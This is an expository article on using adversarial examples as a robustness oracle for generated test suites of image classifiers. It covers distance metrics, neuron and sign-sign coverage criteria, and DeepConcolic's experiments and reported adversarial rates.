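# Adversarial examples as a robustness oracle for generated test suites of image classifiers

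## Why generated test images need an oracle, and what counts as close

A robustness oracle is a rule for testing image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture one label, such as "ostrich" or "7", from a fixed list. A test fails if the classifier gives different labels to two almost identical pictures. Researchers adopted the rule because testing tools can generate images by the thousand, and labelling them all by hand is slow and costly.

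An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that much of this research relies on, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. A neural network passes the list through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to the result. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. The classifier is therefore a function f from ℝᵐ to {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k the number of labels. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. No programmer writes down the rules for recognising a 7, so a tester has no specification to check the answers against.

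People have labelled ordinary test images, so the tester can count the right answers. A test generator alters an existing image, the seed, into a new one that nobody has labelled. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem as the difficulty of getting one. They point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs did not help determine what the outputs should be. Some programs crash when something goes wrong, but classifiers don't. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) observe in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that a network will label any input of the right size, however meaningless.

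A person could label most generated images at a glance, so for image classifiers the oracle problem is mainly one of human effort. An automatic oracle stands in for that person. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. The robustness oracle can fail to meet either condition. It passes a classifier that gives the original and altered images the same wrong label, and it fails one that rightly changes its answer because the alteration turned a 3 into an 8.

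### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The rule grew out of the discovery that very small changes to an image can change a network's answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and every image they tried, the search found a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 (the root-mean-square change per pixel value), which is less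 than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

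What failed here was an assumption that most people would have taken for granted, that a tiny change to a picture leaves its label alone. Its formal version is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x, for a threshold ε, if

for every image x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

One counterexample refutes the statement, but confirming it by testing every allowed image is infeasible, even for a small image and the smallest possible threshold. If each of 784 pixels may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to try, a number with 375 digits. Mathematical verification can sometimes prove the property, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the computation this requires as a serious obstacle for networks of industrial size. Testing is a search for counterexamples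 that doesn't aim to prove the property.

The formula also leaves out correctness, so a network that labels every image "7" counts as perfectly robust. Huang and colleagues therefore include a human judge in their definition of an adversarial example. In their definition, x′ is adversarial if it is close to x, the person and the network give x the same label, and the person keeps that label for x′ but the network does not. An automatic test has no human judge, so it uses a small distance between the images as a substitute for the judgement that nothing important has changed.

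In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on adversarial examples, replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points". The robustness oracle applies the same heuristic to testing. The developers of the testing tool DeepConcolic set it out formally in 2018. It needs a reference set of images whose labels the tester takes as known, and a distance threshold ε. Two images within ε of each other that receive different labels form an adversarial pair.

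### Three ways to measure closeness

Everything now hangs on the word "close". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three distances in wide use. For images x and x′ with pixel values x₁, …, xₙ and x′₁, …, x′ₙ:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, by however much. In colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed.
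- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

We can compare two changes to an MNIST-sized image. The first raises one pixel from 0 to 0.8 and leaves the other 783 unchanged. The second moves every pixel by 1/255, a single brightness step, which gives an L2 distance of √(784 × (1/255)²) = 28/255.

| Change to a 28 × 28 greyscale image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
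|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every pixel changed by 1/255 | 784 | 0.110 | 0.0039 |

Under L0, the single bright dot is the smallest possible change and the faint overall shift is the largest. L2 and L∞ reverse that order, but L2 also depends on image size. On a 512 by 512 greyscale image, the same one-step shift has an L2 distance of 512/255, or about 2.0, while the dot stays at 0.8, so the shift is now the larger change under L2. An L2 threshold therefore means little without the image size.

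Goodfellow and colleagues showed why shifting every pixel by one brightness step can change a classifier's output, though they argued that it ought not to, since 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. For the 784-pixel image and ε = 1/255, the rise is about 3.1m, while the bright dot, at a pixel of average weight, moves the score by only 0.8m. For the 512 by 512 image, the faint shift raises the score by about 1,028m. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues designed a fast attack on the premise that networks behave enough like them, and it worked on a wide variety of models. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network for photographs, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order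 bit of each pixel, which no viewer could detect.

### Test suites and coverage

A test suite is the finite set of images on which a tester runs a classifier. No suite can include every image, so testers want to measure how thorough theirs is. For ordinary software, the usual measure is coverage. A suite with 100% statement coverage runs every line of the program at least once. This measure is nearly worthless for a neural network, which runs the same lines of code for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input gave 100% code coverage for most of their networks.

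They proposed counting neurons instead. A coverage criterion for a network is a list of internal behaviours that the suite should trigger, and its score is the share triggered. In neuron coverage the behaviours are the simplest available: a neuron is covered, in the wording of *RobOT* (2021), if at least one test drives its output above a chosen cutoff. With N for the set of neurons, T for the suite and t for the cutoff,

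neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

In Pei and colleagues' example, a picture of a red car activates five of a toy network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. On real networks, with the cutoff at 0.75, ten random test images never covered more than 34% of the neurons. The whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in three networks of increasing size. Coverage depends heavily on the cutoff, though. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) regard the criterion as weak because a few training images can reach 100% coverage.

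Coverage also guides test generation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes the usual loop: pick a seed, alter it, measure whether the new image raises coverage, use the result to choose the next seed or alteration, and stop at a target score or when the computing budget runs out. This approach is based on the assumption that wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up.

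None of this requires labels, which is much of its appeal. But a coverage score doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right, so the tools also need an oracle. Sun and colleagues used adversarial examples as their proxy for bugs. This gives an adversarial rate, the share of tests or test pairs in a suite that fail the robustness oracle. It differs from robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation.

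### Two other oracles

Testers can also check a classifier on unlabelled images with a differential oracle, which runs several programs built for the same job and reports a failure when they disagree. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, applies this oracle to three networks per dataset. It starts from a seed image that all three label alike, then adjusts the image step by step to try to lower one network's score for that label while keeping the others' scores high. At the same time, it tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has covered. From 2,000 MNIST seeds, it produced between 827 and 1,968 images on which the networks disagreed, depending on which network it targeted.

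With this oracle, the changes need not be tiny. DeepXplore can darken a whole scene or black out part of it, and it needs no threshold ε. However, it requires at least two networks and misses any mistake that all of them share. Pei and colleagues thought independently built networks were unlikely to share mistakes, but earlier results from Szegedy and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Adversarial images made for one MNIST network also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time. That figure is only an upper limit on how often the oracle would miss such images for that pair, because two fooled networks may give different wrong labels, which the oracle would detect.

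A metamorphic oracle needs only one program, run twice. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the value of sin(0.7) but knows it must equal sin(π − 0.7), so a program that returns two different numbers has a bug. For images, the known relation is usually that some transformation should not change the answer. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) cites a method that changes the weather in driving scenes and checks that the driving system's output stays consistent.

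The robustness oracle can be seen as a metamorphic oracle that permits any change of size at most ε. It uses a numerical limit to define the permitted changes, whereas the weather test relies on someone's judgement that rain does not change the road's shape.

All of these remain in use. Duan and colleagues evaluate their 2026 tool by whether a network's label for a generated image differs from its label for the seed, and separately by whether two networks disagree. They do not treat a changed label as a definite error. *VLTest* (2026), a tool for testing models that take both an image and text, uses another model as the judge. That model first decides, without seeing the output under test, whether the altered input still has the seed's answer. Human labels on a sample of the reported failures measure how often the verdicts are right.

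### The choices behind a reported count

Anyone who reports a number of adversarial pairs has already made three choices, the first being how to generate the tests. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons made no errors on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and misclassified 4.3% of images when the noise was three times as strong. It misclassified every image from the adversarial search, although their average distortion was only 0.065. The same network would therefore have had an adversarial rate near zero on a suite of noisy images and a rate of one on a suite of searched images.

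The choice of distance also affects which pairs count as failures. With an L∞ threshold of 0.1, the faint overall shift in the table above counts as close and the bright dot does not, while an L0 threshold of ten pixels reverses this. A pair outside the threshold cannot count as a failure whatever its labels, so the two testers would be counting different events. Sun and colleagues report no consensus on which norm is best and suspect that the answer varies with the problem. Carlini and Wagner decline to pick one because, they argue, no distance matches human perception perfectly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that a single norm is not enough.

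Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ threshold, ε, of 0.007 for a photograph and 0.25 for MNIST, where it allows every pixel to change by about 64 brightness steps. They defended the larger value by arguing that people can still read the digits after such a change, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. At 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. For a fixed suite, raising ε can only add adversarial pairs or leave their number unchanged. Some of the added pairs may include images that have changed so much that the new label is correct.

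## The DeepConcolic experiment of 2018

DeepConcolic generates images to raise a coverage score and applies the robustness oracle to them afterwards. Sun, Wu and colleagues presented it in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) as the first concolic testing method for neural networks. Concolic testing, whose name joins "concrete" and "symbolic", comes from ordinary software testing. A concolic tester runs a program on a concrete input, picks a path through the code that the run did not take, and uses a constraint solver to compute an input that would take it. Random inputs tend to follow the same few paths, and solving for every path takes far too much computation, so the tester uses the concrete runs to help decide which paths to solve for.

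The paper exists as a preprint and as a conference version from September 2018. The two differ slightly in their definitions and considerably in the adversarial rates they report.

### Activation patterns and coverage requirements

Neurons can play the role of branches when testing a network, since its code has no branches worth covering. In the networks that DeepConcolic tests, each hidden neuron (one between the input and the final scores) adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a value u. It then applies the ReLU function, which outputs u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. For any one image, each hidden neuron is therefore either on (u is positive) or off, and the list of these states is the image's activation pattern.

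Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, each neuron that is on outputs its weighted sum, each neuron that is off outputs zero, and each final score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Solvers are good at such linear problems. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Sun and colleagues consider covering them all intractable, so they use coverage criteria to select a manageable subset.

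They tested three criteria. For neuron coverage they set the cutoff at zero, so the requirement for each hidden neuron is that at least one test turns it on. Neuron boundary coverage has two requirements per neuron. Given an upper bound hₙ and a lower bound lₙ chosen in advance for neuron n, the suite T must satisfy

u(n, x) > hₙ for some x in T, and u(n, x) < lₙ for some x in T.

The criterion uses the value before ReLU because ReLU's output is never negative. It is meant to reach corner cases, and a test suite can activate every neuron without meeting any of its requirements. The third criterion, sign-sign coverage, concerns pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

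### From an unmet requirement to a new image

The tool starts with a suite containing only the starting image or images, and crosses off every requirement that the suite already meets. It then picks one of the remaining requirements, along with the existing test that comes closest to meeting it. For neuron coverage, it runs the existing tests and looks for a switched-off neuron whose u is just below zero. Because layers work on different scales, the tool multiplies each value by a constant for its layer. Sun and colleagues give the example of two successive layers whose lowest values are −10 and −100. After scaling, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is closer to turning on than a neuron at −1 in the first.

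Given a chosen test t and a chosen neuron in layer k, the tool specifies a new activation pattern in which this neuron is on and every neuron in the earlier layers keeps the state it had for t. The pattern leaves neurons in later layers free because they don't influence the chosen neuron. The tool then looks for an image x that produces this pattern and is as close to t as possible.

That is a linear program, a problem in which a solver minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the pixel values of x, the values inside the neurons and one extra number, d:

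minimise d, subject to

- xᵢ − tᵢ ≤ d and tᵢ − xᵢ ≤ d for every pixel i,
- u equals its weighted sum, for every neuron up to layer k,
- u ≥ 0 for every neuron that should be on, and u < 0 for every neuron that should be off.

The first line requires d to be at least as large as the change in any single pixel, so the smallest possible d is the L∞ distance between x and t. For an MNIST image, this line amounts to 1,568 linear inequalities, two per pixel. Sun, Huang and Kroening had used the same encoding earlier in 2018, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

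The two-pixel image t = (0.20, 0.50) illustrates the method. Suppose the target neuron computes u = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2. At t, u is −0.3, so the neuron is off. Raising the first pixel by d and lowering the second by d raises u by 3d, so d = 0.1 is just enough to bring u to the threshold of 0. The new image is (0.30, 0.40).

L2 does not fit this scheme because it squares the change in each pixel, and a square is not a weighted sum. The constraints on the neurons could stay as they are, but the tester would need a solver for quadratic problems. In the two-pixel case, the closest image under L2 is (0.32, 0.44), at a distance of about 0.134. L0 counts changed pixels, so it is not linear either. In the two-pixel case, changing the first pixel alone is enough, giving (0.35, 0.50). The same seed and requirement therefore lead to a different test image under each of the three distances. For L0, DeepConcolic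 replaces the linear program with a general optimisation search, which was so slow for sign-sign coverage that Sun and colleagues left that combination out of their results.

The image the solver returns is the closest only among images with the pattern it was given. A different pattern in the earlier neurons might allow a closer image, or allow one where the solver found none, so a failed attempt does not prove that a requirement is impossible to meet. For neuron boundary coverage, the tool keeps t's whole pattern and adds a constraint that pushes the neuron past the nearer of its two bounds.

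The tool then checks whether the new image is valid. If it is, the image joins the suite and can serve as the starting point for further images. If not, the tool tries another combination of test and requirement. The check is needed because the linear program only keeps each image close to its parent, which may itself be a generated image. Two moves of 0.2 in the same direction, for example, produce an image 0.4 away from the seed.

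The oracle runs only after the loop ends, when the suite has met every requirement or the tool has stopped trying to meet the rest. Sun and colleagues count this separation as an advantage and note that the other tools they compare build the oracle into the goal of the search. DeepXplore, for instance, searches for images on which networks disagree, whereas DeepConcolic searches for activations and produces changed labels only as a by-product. DeepConcolic's adversarial rate is therefore the share of images generated for coverage that happen to fail, which can be far below the share of images for which a determined attacker could find a failure.

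### Definitions 11 and 12

The preprint gives the validity check in Definition 11 and the oracle in Definition 12. Here, O is the reference set, ε is the threshold (b in the paper), and label(x) is the label the network gives to x.

- Definition 11: a test t′ is valid if at least one image t in O satisfies distance(t, t′) ≤ ε.
- Definition 12: a test t′ passes the robustness oracle if label(t′) = label(O(t′)), where O(t′) is the image in O closest to t′.

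A test is valid if any reference image is within ε of it, but only the nearest reference image determines whether it passes. Suppose ε is 0.3 in L∞ and the network correctly classifies two reference images, p = (0.20, 0.50) with label A and q = (0.60, 0.50) with label B. The test (0.35, 0.50), the one-pixel change from above, is 0.15 from p and 0.25 from q, so it is valid and its nearest reference is p. If the network labels it B, the test fails, even though q is also within ε and has label B. It would pass under a rule that accepted the label of any reference image within ε.

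A second test, (0.35, 0.95), differs from both references by 0.45 in its second pixel. It is invalid, so the tool discards it whatever label the network gives it.

The definitions don't determine whether the failure at (0.35, 0.50) is a real error, because the correct label changes from A to B somewhere between p and q and nobody has specified where. The conflict arises because p and q are only 0.4 apart. A test can lie within ε of two references only if they are at most 2ε apart, so with ε below 0.2 no test could have been close to both. With a threshold of 0.3, any two differently labelled reference images less than 0.6 apart have a disputed zone between them, which the nearest-reference rule divides in half.

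The definitions also don't say how to break ties. Under L0, (0.35, 0.50) differs from p and q by one pixel each, so neither is nearest and the verdict depends on which one the program picks. Ties should be rare under L∞, where distances can take many values, but they are much more likely under L0 because its distances are small whole numbers.

A more serious gap arises when the network misclassifies a reference image. Definition 12 compares two outputs of the network and does not use the known label. Suppose the network labels p as B, but its correct label is A. The table gives the verdicts for a test whose nearest reference is p, under Definition 12 and under a rule that compares the network's label for the test with p's known label.

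| Network's label for p | Network's label for the test | Definition 12 | Comparison with the known label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | pass | pass |
| A | B | fail | fail |
| B | A | fail | pass |
| B | B | pass | fail |

If A is the correct label for the test, the verdicts in the last two rows are reversed, because the network fails when it gives the correct label and passes when it repeats its mistake.

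The preprint rules this out by requiring O to contain only correctly classified images, but it gives the training dataset as an example, and a network may misclassify some of its training images. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 95.3% accuracy on the 50,000 training images. About 2,350 of them would have been bad references. The conference version requires only that the correct labels be known, so the problem remains. Removing the images that the network misclassifies before testing starts would fix it. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide to later versions of the tool, describes an oracle that compares each test with a close input "known to be correctly classified by the model", and the program selects its seeds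 to meet this condition.

### Pairs inside the suite, or a test and a reference

The introduction to the 2018 preprint describes a different oracle, which looks for adversarial pairs inside the suite. Definition 12 compares each test with an image from outside the suite or with a seed, never with another test.

The two rules can give different results. For example, if the network labels the generated tests (0.30, 0.40) and (0.35, 0.50) both as B, they don't form an adversarial pair. But p is the nearest reference to both, so if the network labels p as A, both tests fail Definition 12. The results differ less in practice because DeepConcolic keeps the seed in the suite. If p is the seed, each test forms an adversarial pair with it.

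The rules also produce different rates. Suppose a suite contains 100 images, all within ε of one another and of a single reference labelled A, and the network labels 90 of them A and ten B. Under Definition 12, ten of the 100 tests fail, a rate of 10%. Comparing the images in pairs gives a rate of 18%, because 900 (90 × 10) of the 4,950 pairs have different labels. Sun and colleagues report their rates as shares of the test suite, which fits Definition 12.

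Comparing n tests with one another takes n(n − 1)/2 distance calculations, while finding the nearest of |O| reference images for each test takes n × |O|. With 2,000 tests and 50,000 reference images, the first method takes about 2 million calculations and the second takes 100 million. Comparing tests with one another requires fewer calculations as long as the suite is no more than twice as large as the reference set. It also needs no known labels, although it doesn't show which member of a pair is misclassified.

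Generating the images takes much longer than either search. One hundred million L∞ distances between MNIST images take about 78 billion subtractions, or 78 seconds at a billion per second. In one demonstration by Berthier and colleagues, ten rounds of the linear program took just under 15 minutes with a basic solver, covering only the first layer of neurons in a medium-sized network. At that pace, 2,000 images would take about two days. When the group targeted sign-sign coverage, a typical linear program had more than 100,000 constraints.

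### The set-up

Sun and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Both networks begin with four convolutional layers, in which each neuron's output depends on a small patch of the image.

To collect adversarial examples, the researchers set the threshold at 0.3 for L∞ and at 100 pixels for L0 on both datasets. The L∞ threshold lets every pixel value change by up to 76 of the 255 brightness steps. The experiment did not examine whether people would still give such an image its original label. One hundred pixels make up 13% of an MNIST image and 10% of a CIFAR-10 image.

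The tool started from a single seed for neuron coverage. For the other two criteria, it started from 1,000 sampled images to improve performance, and it targeted only some of the neurons. The conference version adds a 12-hour time limit and averages its coverage results over at least ten runs.

In the preprint, Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic's neuron coverage with DeepXplore's, starting each tool from one randomly chosen image. On the MNIST network, DeepConcolic reached 97.89% with L∞, against 80.5% to 82.5% for DeepXplore's three kinds of image change. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 99.69% with L0 but only 89.59% with L∞, practically level with DeepXplore's best result of 89.5%. The comparison favors DeepConcolic because it ignores speed, and DeepXplore was the faster tool, finishing within seconds.

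### Adversarial rates

The next table gives results for every combination Sun and colleagues ran. The smallest distance is that of the closest adversarial example found. These distances are the same in both versions of the paper, and the coverage scores come from the preprint.

| Distance | Criterion | Network | Adversarial rate, conference version | Adversarial rate, preprint | Coverage | Smallest distance |
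|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Neuron coverage | MNIST | 13.93% | 9.69% | 97.89% | 0.0039 |
| L∞ | Neuron coverage | CIFAR-10 | 0.79% | 0.32% | 89.59% | 0.0039 |
| L∞ | Sign-sign coverage | MNIST | 0.02% | 0.37% | 94.10% | 0.1215 |
| L∞ | Sign-sign coverage | CIFAR-10 | 0.36% | 1.74% | 100% | 0.0039 |
| L∞ | Neuron boundary coverage | MNIST | 0.20% | 0.83% | 60.74% | 0.0806 |
| L∞ | Neuron boundary coverage | CIFAR-10 | 7.71% | 7.01% | 85.57% | 0.0113 |
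| L0 | Neuron coverage | MNIST | 0.53% | 0.07% | 97.24% | 1 pixel |
| L0 | Neuron coverage | CIFAR-10 | 5.59% | 13.91% | 99.69% | 1 pixel |
| L0 | Neuron boundary coverage | MNIST | 0.09% | 0.06% | 48.52% | 1 pixel |
| L0 | Neuron boundary coverage | CIFAR-10 | 4.13% | 4.30% | 100% | 1 pixel |

In the conference version, which of the two networks appears less robust depends on the coverage criterion and the distance metric. With neuron coverage and L∞, the MNIST network appears less robust, at 13.93% against 0.79% for the CIFAR-10 network. Switching to L0 with the same criterion reverses the order, with 0.53% for MNIST and 5.59% for CIFAR-10. Keeping L∞ but switching to neuron boundary coverage also reverses it, with 0.20% for MNIST and 7.71% for CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage with L∞ is the only one of the table's five comparisons in which the MNIST network fails more often.

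The preprint has the same order in all five, but its individual rates differ from those in the conference version. The CIFAR-10 rate for neuron coverage with L0 fell from 13.91% in the preprint to 5.59% in the conference version, and the MNIST rate for sign-sign coverage fell from 0.37% to 0.02%, while others rose. I would trust the orderings more than any single percentage, though even the orderings rest on one network per dataset.

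Rows for different criteria are even harder to compare, because the runs started with different numbers of images. A neuron-coverage run starts from a single image, so its rate mostly reflects the inputs around that image. The other runs started with 1,000 images. If those count as part of the suite, as the single seed does, they lower the rate, because a correctly classified starting image that is also in the reference set is its own nearest reference and can't fail. With 1,000 starting images and 1,000 generated ones, 20 failures would be 1% of the suite but 2% of the generated images.

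Sun and colleagues concluded from the reversals that different criteria complement each other and that researchers who design criteria should examine them with different distances. They did not claim to have ranked the two networks.

### The smallest distances

The smallest change an ordinary image file can record is one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.0039) under L∞ and one pixel under L0. DeepConcolic found adversarial examples at both limits. An entry of 0.0039 means that in at least one failing test no pixel value changed by more than one brightness step. An entry of one pixel may still reflect a large change, since that pixel could have gone from black to white. Each entry describes only the closest failure, so the entries don't show how far away the typical failure was.

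The limit of 1/255 can also be a setting of the tool. In the version that Berthier and colleagues describe, the linear program has a minimum distance as well as a goal of staying close. For each new image, the tool draws this minimum at random from a range that starts at 1/255 for images and extends 0.1 further by default. Without a minimum, the solver could return a change too small for an image file to store.

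The column also shows how much the failure rates depend on the threshold. On the MNIST network, the closest L∞ failures were at 0.1215 for sign-sign coverage and 0.0806 for neuron boundary coverage. With a threshold of 0.05, both rates would have been zero on the same images, while the CIFAR-10 network would still have had failures under all three criteria. Raising the threshold does not necessarily raise the rate, because it can add valid tests that pass as well as ones that fail. For example, if two of ten valid tests fail and a larger threshold admits ten more, one of which fails, the rate drops from 20% to 15%.

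### Searching against sampling

Another experiment in the paper does not use labels. It measures how much a network's outputs change relative to the change in the image, a ratio whose largest possible value is the Lipschitz constant. For one MNIST image, Sun and colleagues generated a million random pairs of nearby images and found a highest ratio of 3.23. Their search method reached 10.38. They argue that a large constant indicates a network more vulnerable to adversarial changes. If so, random sampling would have made this network look about three times as stable as it was.

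Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, found a similar gap using labels. Their tool, DeepCT, also solves linear programs that minimise the L∞ distance from a seed, and its coverage criterion requires combinations of neurons in the same layer to be on and off. They took 1,000 MNIST images that both of their networks classified correctly, and set the threshold at 0.15. Ten thousand random changes per image produced a failure for 194 images on one network and 178 on the other, 266 different images in all. They then sampled 50 of the 734 images for which random testing had found no failures. On these, 9.91% of DeepCT's tests were adversarial for the first network and 9.98% for the second.

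### Tools that kept the rule

DeepCT compares each test with its own seed, which is simpler than finding the nearest reference and avoids misclassified references, since the seeds were all classified correctly. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the same idea in *testRNN*, a tool for recurrent networks, which read their input as a sequence. They demonstrated the tool on a network that reads an MNIST digit row by row. A test is valid if it lies within a set Euclidean (L2) distance of a seed, and a valid test that the network misclassifies counts as adversarial. testRNN can use L2 distance because it alters images by following gradients rather than solving a linear program.

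Huang and colleagues also plotted the number of adversarial examples in a suite of 2,000 tests against the distance allowed, and suggested comparing networks by the area under that curve. The tester then doesn't have to pick a single threshold, but still has to decide where the curve ends.

DeepConcolic kept the oracle, and by 2021 its default threshold was 1/4. Berthier and colleagues demonstrated the tool on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In under a minute, 100 rounds of the L0 search produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial. Ten rounds of the L∞ search produced ten tests, none of them adversarial. For data from motion sensors, they added a second filter that rejects statistical outliers, because a small change can turn a set of sensor readings into one that no real movement would produce. They saw no need for this filter with images, where any combination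 of pixel values is still a picture.

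## Ten MNIST networks compared by adversarial rate

The DeepConcolic experiment did not rank its two networks, but in an overlapping study, three of its authors used adversarial rates to compare ten networks they had trained on MNIST. They generated a test suite for each network and proposed that a network counts as robust if its suite has high coverage and few failures. The study first appeared in 2018 as the preprint *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. The journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), adds experiments and leaves the results for the ten networks unchanged.

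### Sign-sign coverage

The study's main coverage criterion adapts a rule for testing avionics software, modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program decides something by checking whether "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" is true. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. For a neuron i and a neuron j in the next layer, sign-sign coverage requires two images such that

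- neuron i is on for one image and off for the other,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its state,
- neuron j is on for one image and off for the other.

The coverage score is the share of neuron pairs (i, j) for which the suite contains two such images.

The paper illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs, s and t, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer computes a₁ = 4s + t, a₂ = −2t and a₃ = t − s. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and the first neuron of the second layer computes b₁ = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃. The table shows the values before ReLU for two pairs of s and t.

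| Input (s, t) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| State | changes | stays on | stays off | changes |

In this study a neuron at exactly zero counts as on, so a₂ is on for both inputs. Only a₁ changes state in the first layer, and b₁ changes state in the second, so the two inputs cover the pair (a₁, b₁).

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the second, but the example doesn't quite support that. Switching a₁ off removes 0.8 from b₁ and leaves it at zero, which still counts as on. Neuron b₁ turns off because a₂ rises from 0 to 2, which subtracts 14. The criterion fixes the other neurons' states but lets their values vary, so a suite can cover a pair of neurons without showing that one controls the other.

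Three sibling criteria replace one or both changes of state with a large change in value:

- Value-sign coverage: no neuron in the first layer changes state, but neuron j does. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) take b₃ from 8 to −0.5 without switching any first-layer neuron.
- Sign-value coverage: neuron i alone changes state in its layer, while j keeps its state but changes a lot in value. The inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1) switch a₁ and take b₂ from 12 to 2.1.
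- Value-value coverage: no neuron in the first layer changes state and neither does j, but j's value changes a lot. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) take b₃ from 8 to 2.7.

The tester decides how large a change has to be. In the experiments, neuron j's value had to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage. To save time, the researchers set no minimum for the change in neuron i's value. Value-sign and value-value coverage then have only one requirement for each neuron j, however many neurons are in the previous layer.

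### Coverage from ordinary images

Ordinary test images satisfy few of the sign-sign requirements. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of standard test sets in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, using groups of neurons instead of single neurons. The MNIST test set covered 5.77% of the requirements for a small network, LeNet-1, and the CIFAR-10 test set covered 24.66% for the deeper ResNet20. Both sets reached 100% neuron coverage with the cutoff at zero.

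The 2019 paper also tests whether sign-sign coverage reflects how much of a network's task a suite exercises, which the researchers call functional coverage. They ran the ten networks on all the zeros in the MNIST validation set, then on all the zeros and ones, and so on up to all ten digits, assuming that a suite with three of the ten digits exercises about three tenths of the task. Neuron coverage was already above 90% for every network with zeros alone, but sign-sign coverage rose roughly linearly as they added digits. They concluded that sign-sign coverage is a good proxy for functional coverage.

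However, each extra digit also added about a thousand images, and more images offer more chances to find a suitable pair, so some of the rise may come from the size of the suite. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of images would separate the effect of suite size from that of adding digits. The experiment also used no oracle, so its result has no bearing on failures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a negative correlation (−0.54) between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images in a suite.

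### A gradient search for large networks

For the ten MNIST networks, the researchers generated images with the linear program that DeepConcolic also uses. Each solver call took less than a second on the networks they timed, but the method does not scale to networks with millions of neurons. For those they wrote a search based on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the network's output changes as each pixel changes. It works as follows:

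1. Take a labelled image x₁ and make an altered copy, x₂. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues supplies the first alteration and the first step size.
2. If x₁ and x₂ meet the coverage requirement, stop and keep both.
3. If too many other neurons have changed state, move x₂ back towards x₁ by following the gradient down. Otherwise, move it further away by following the gradient up.
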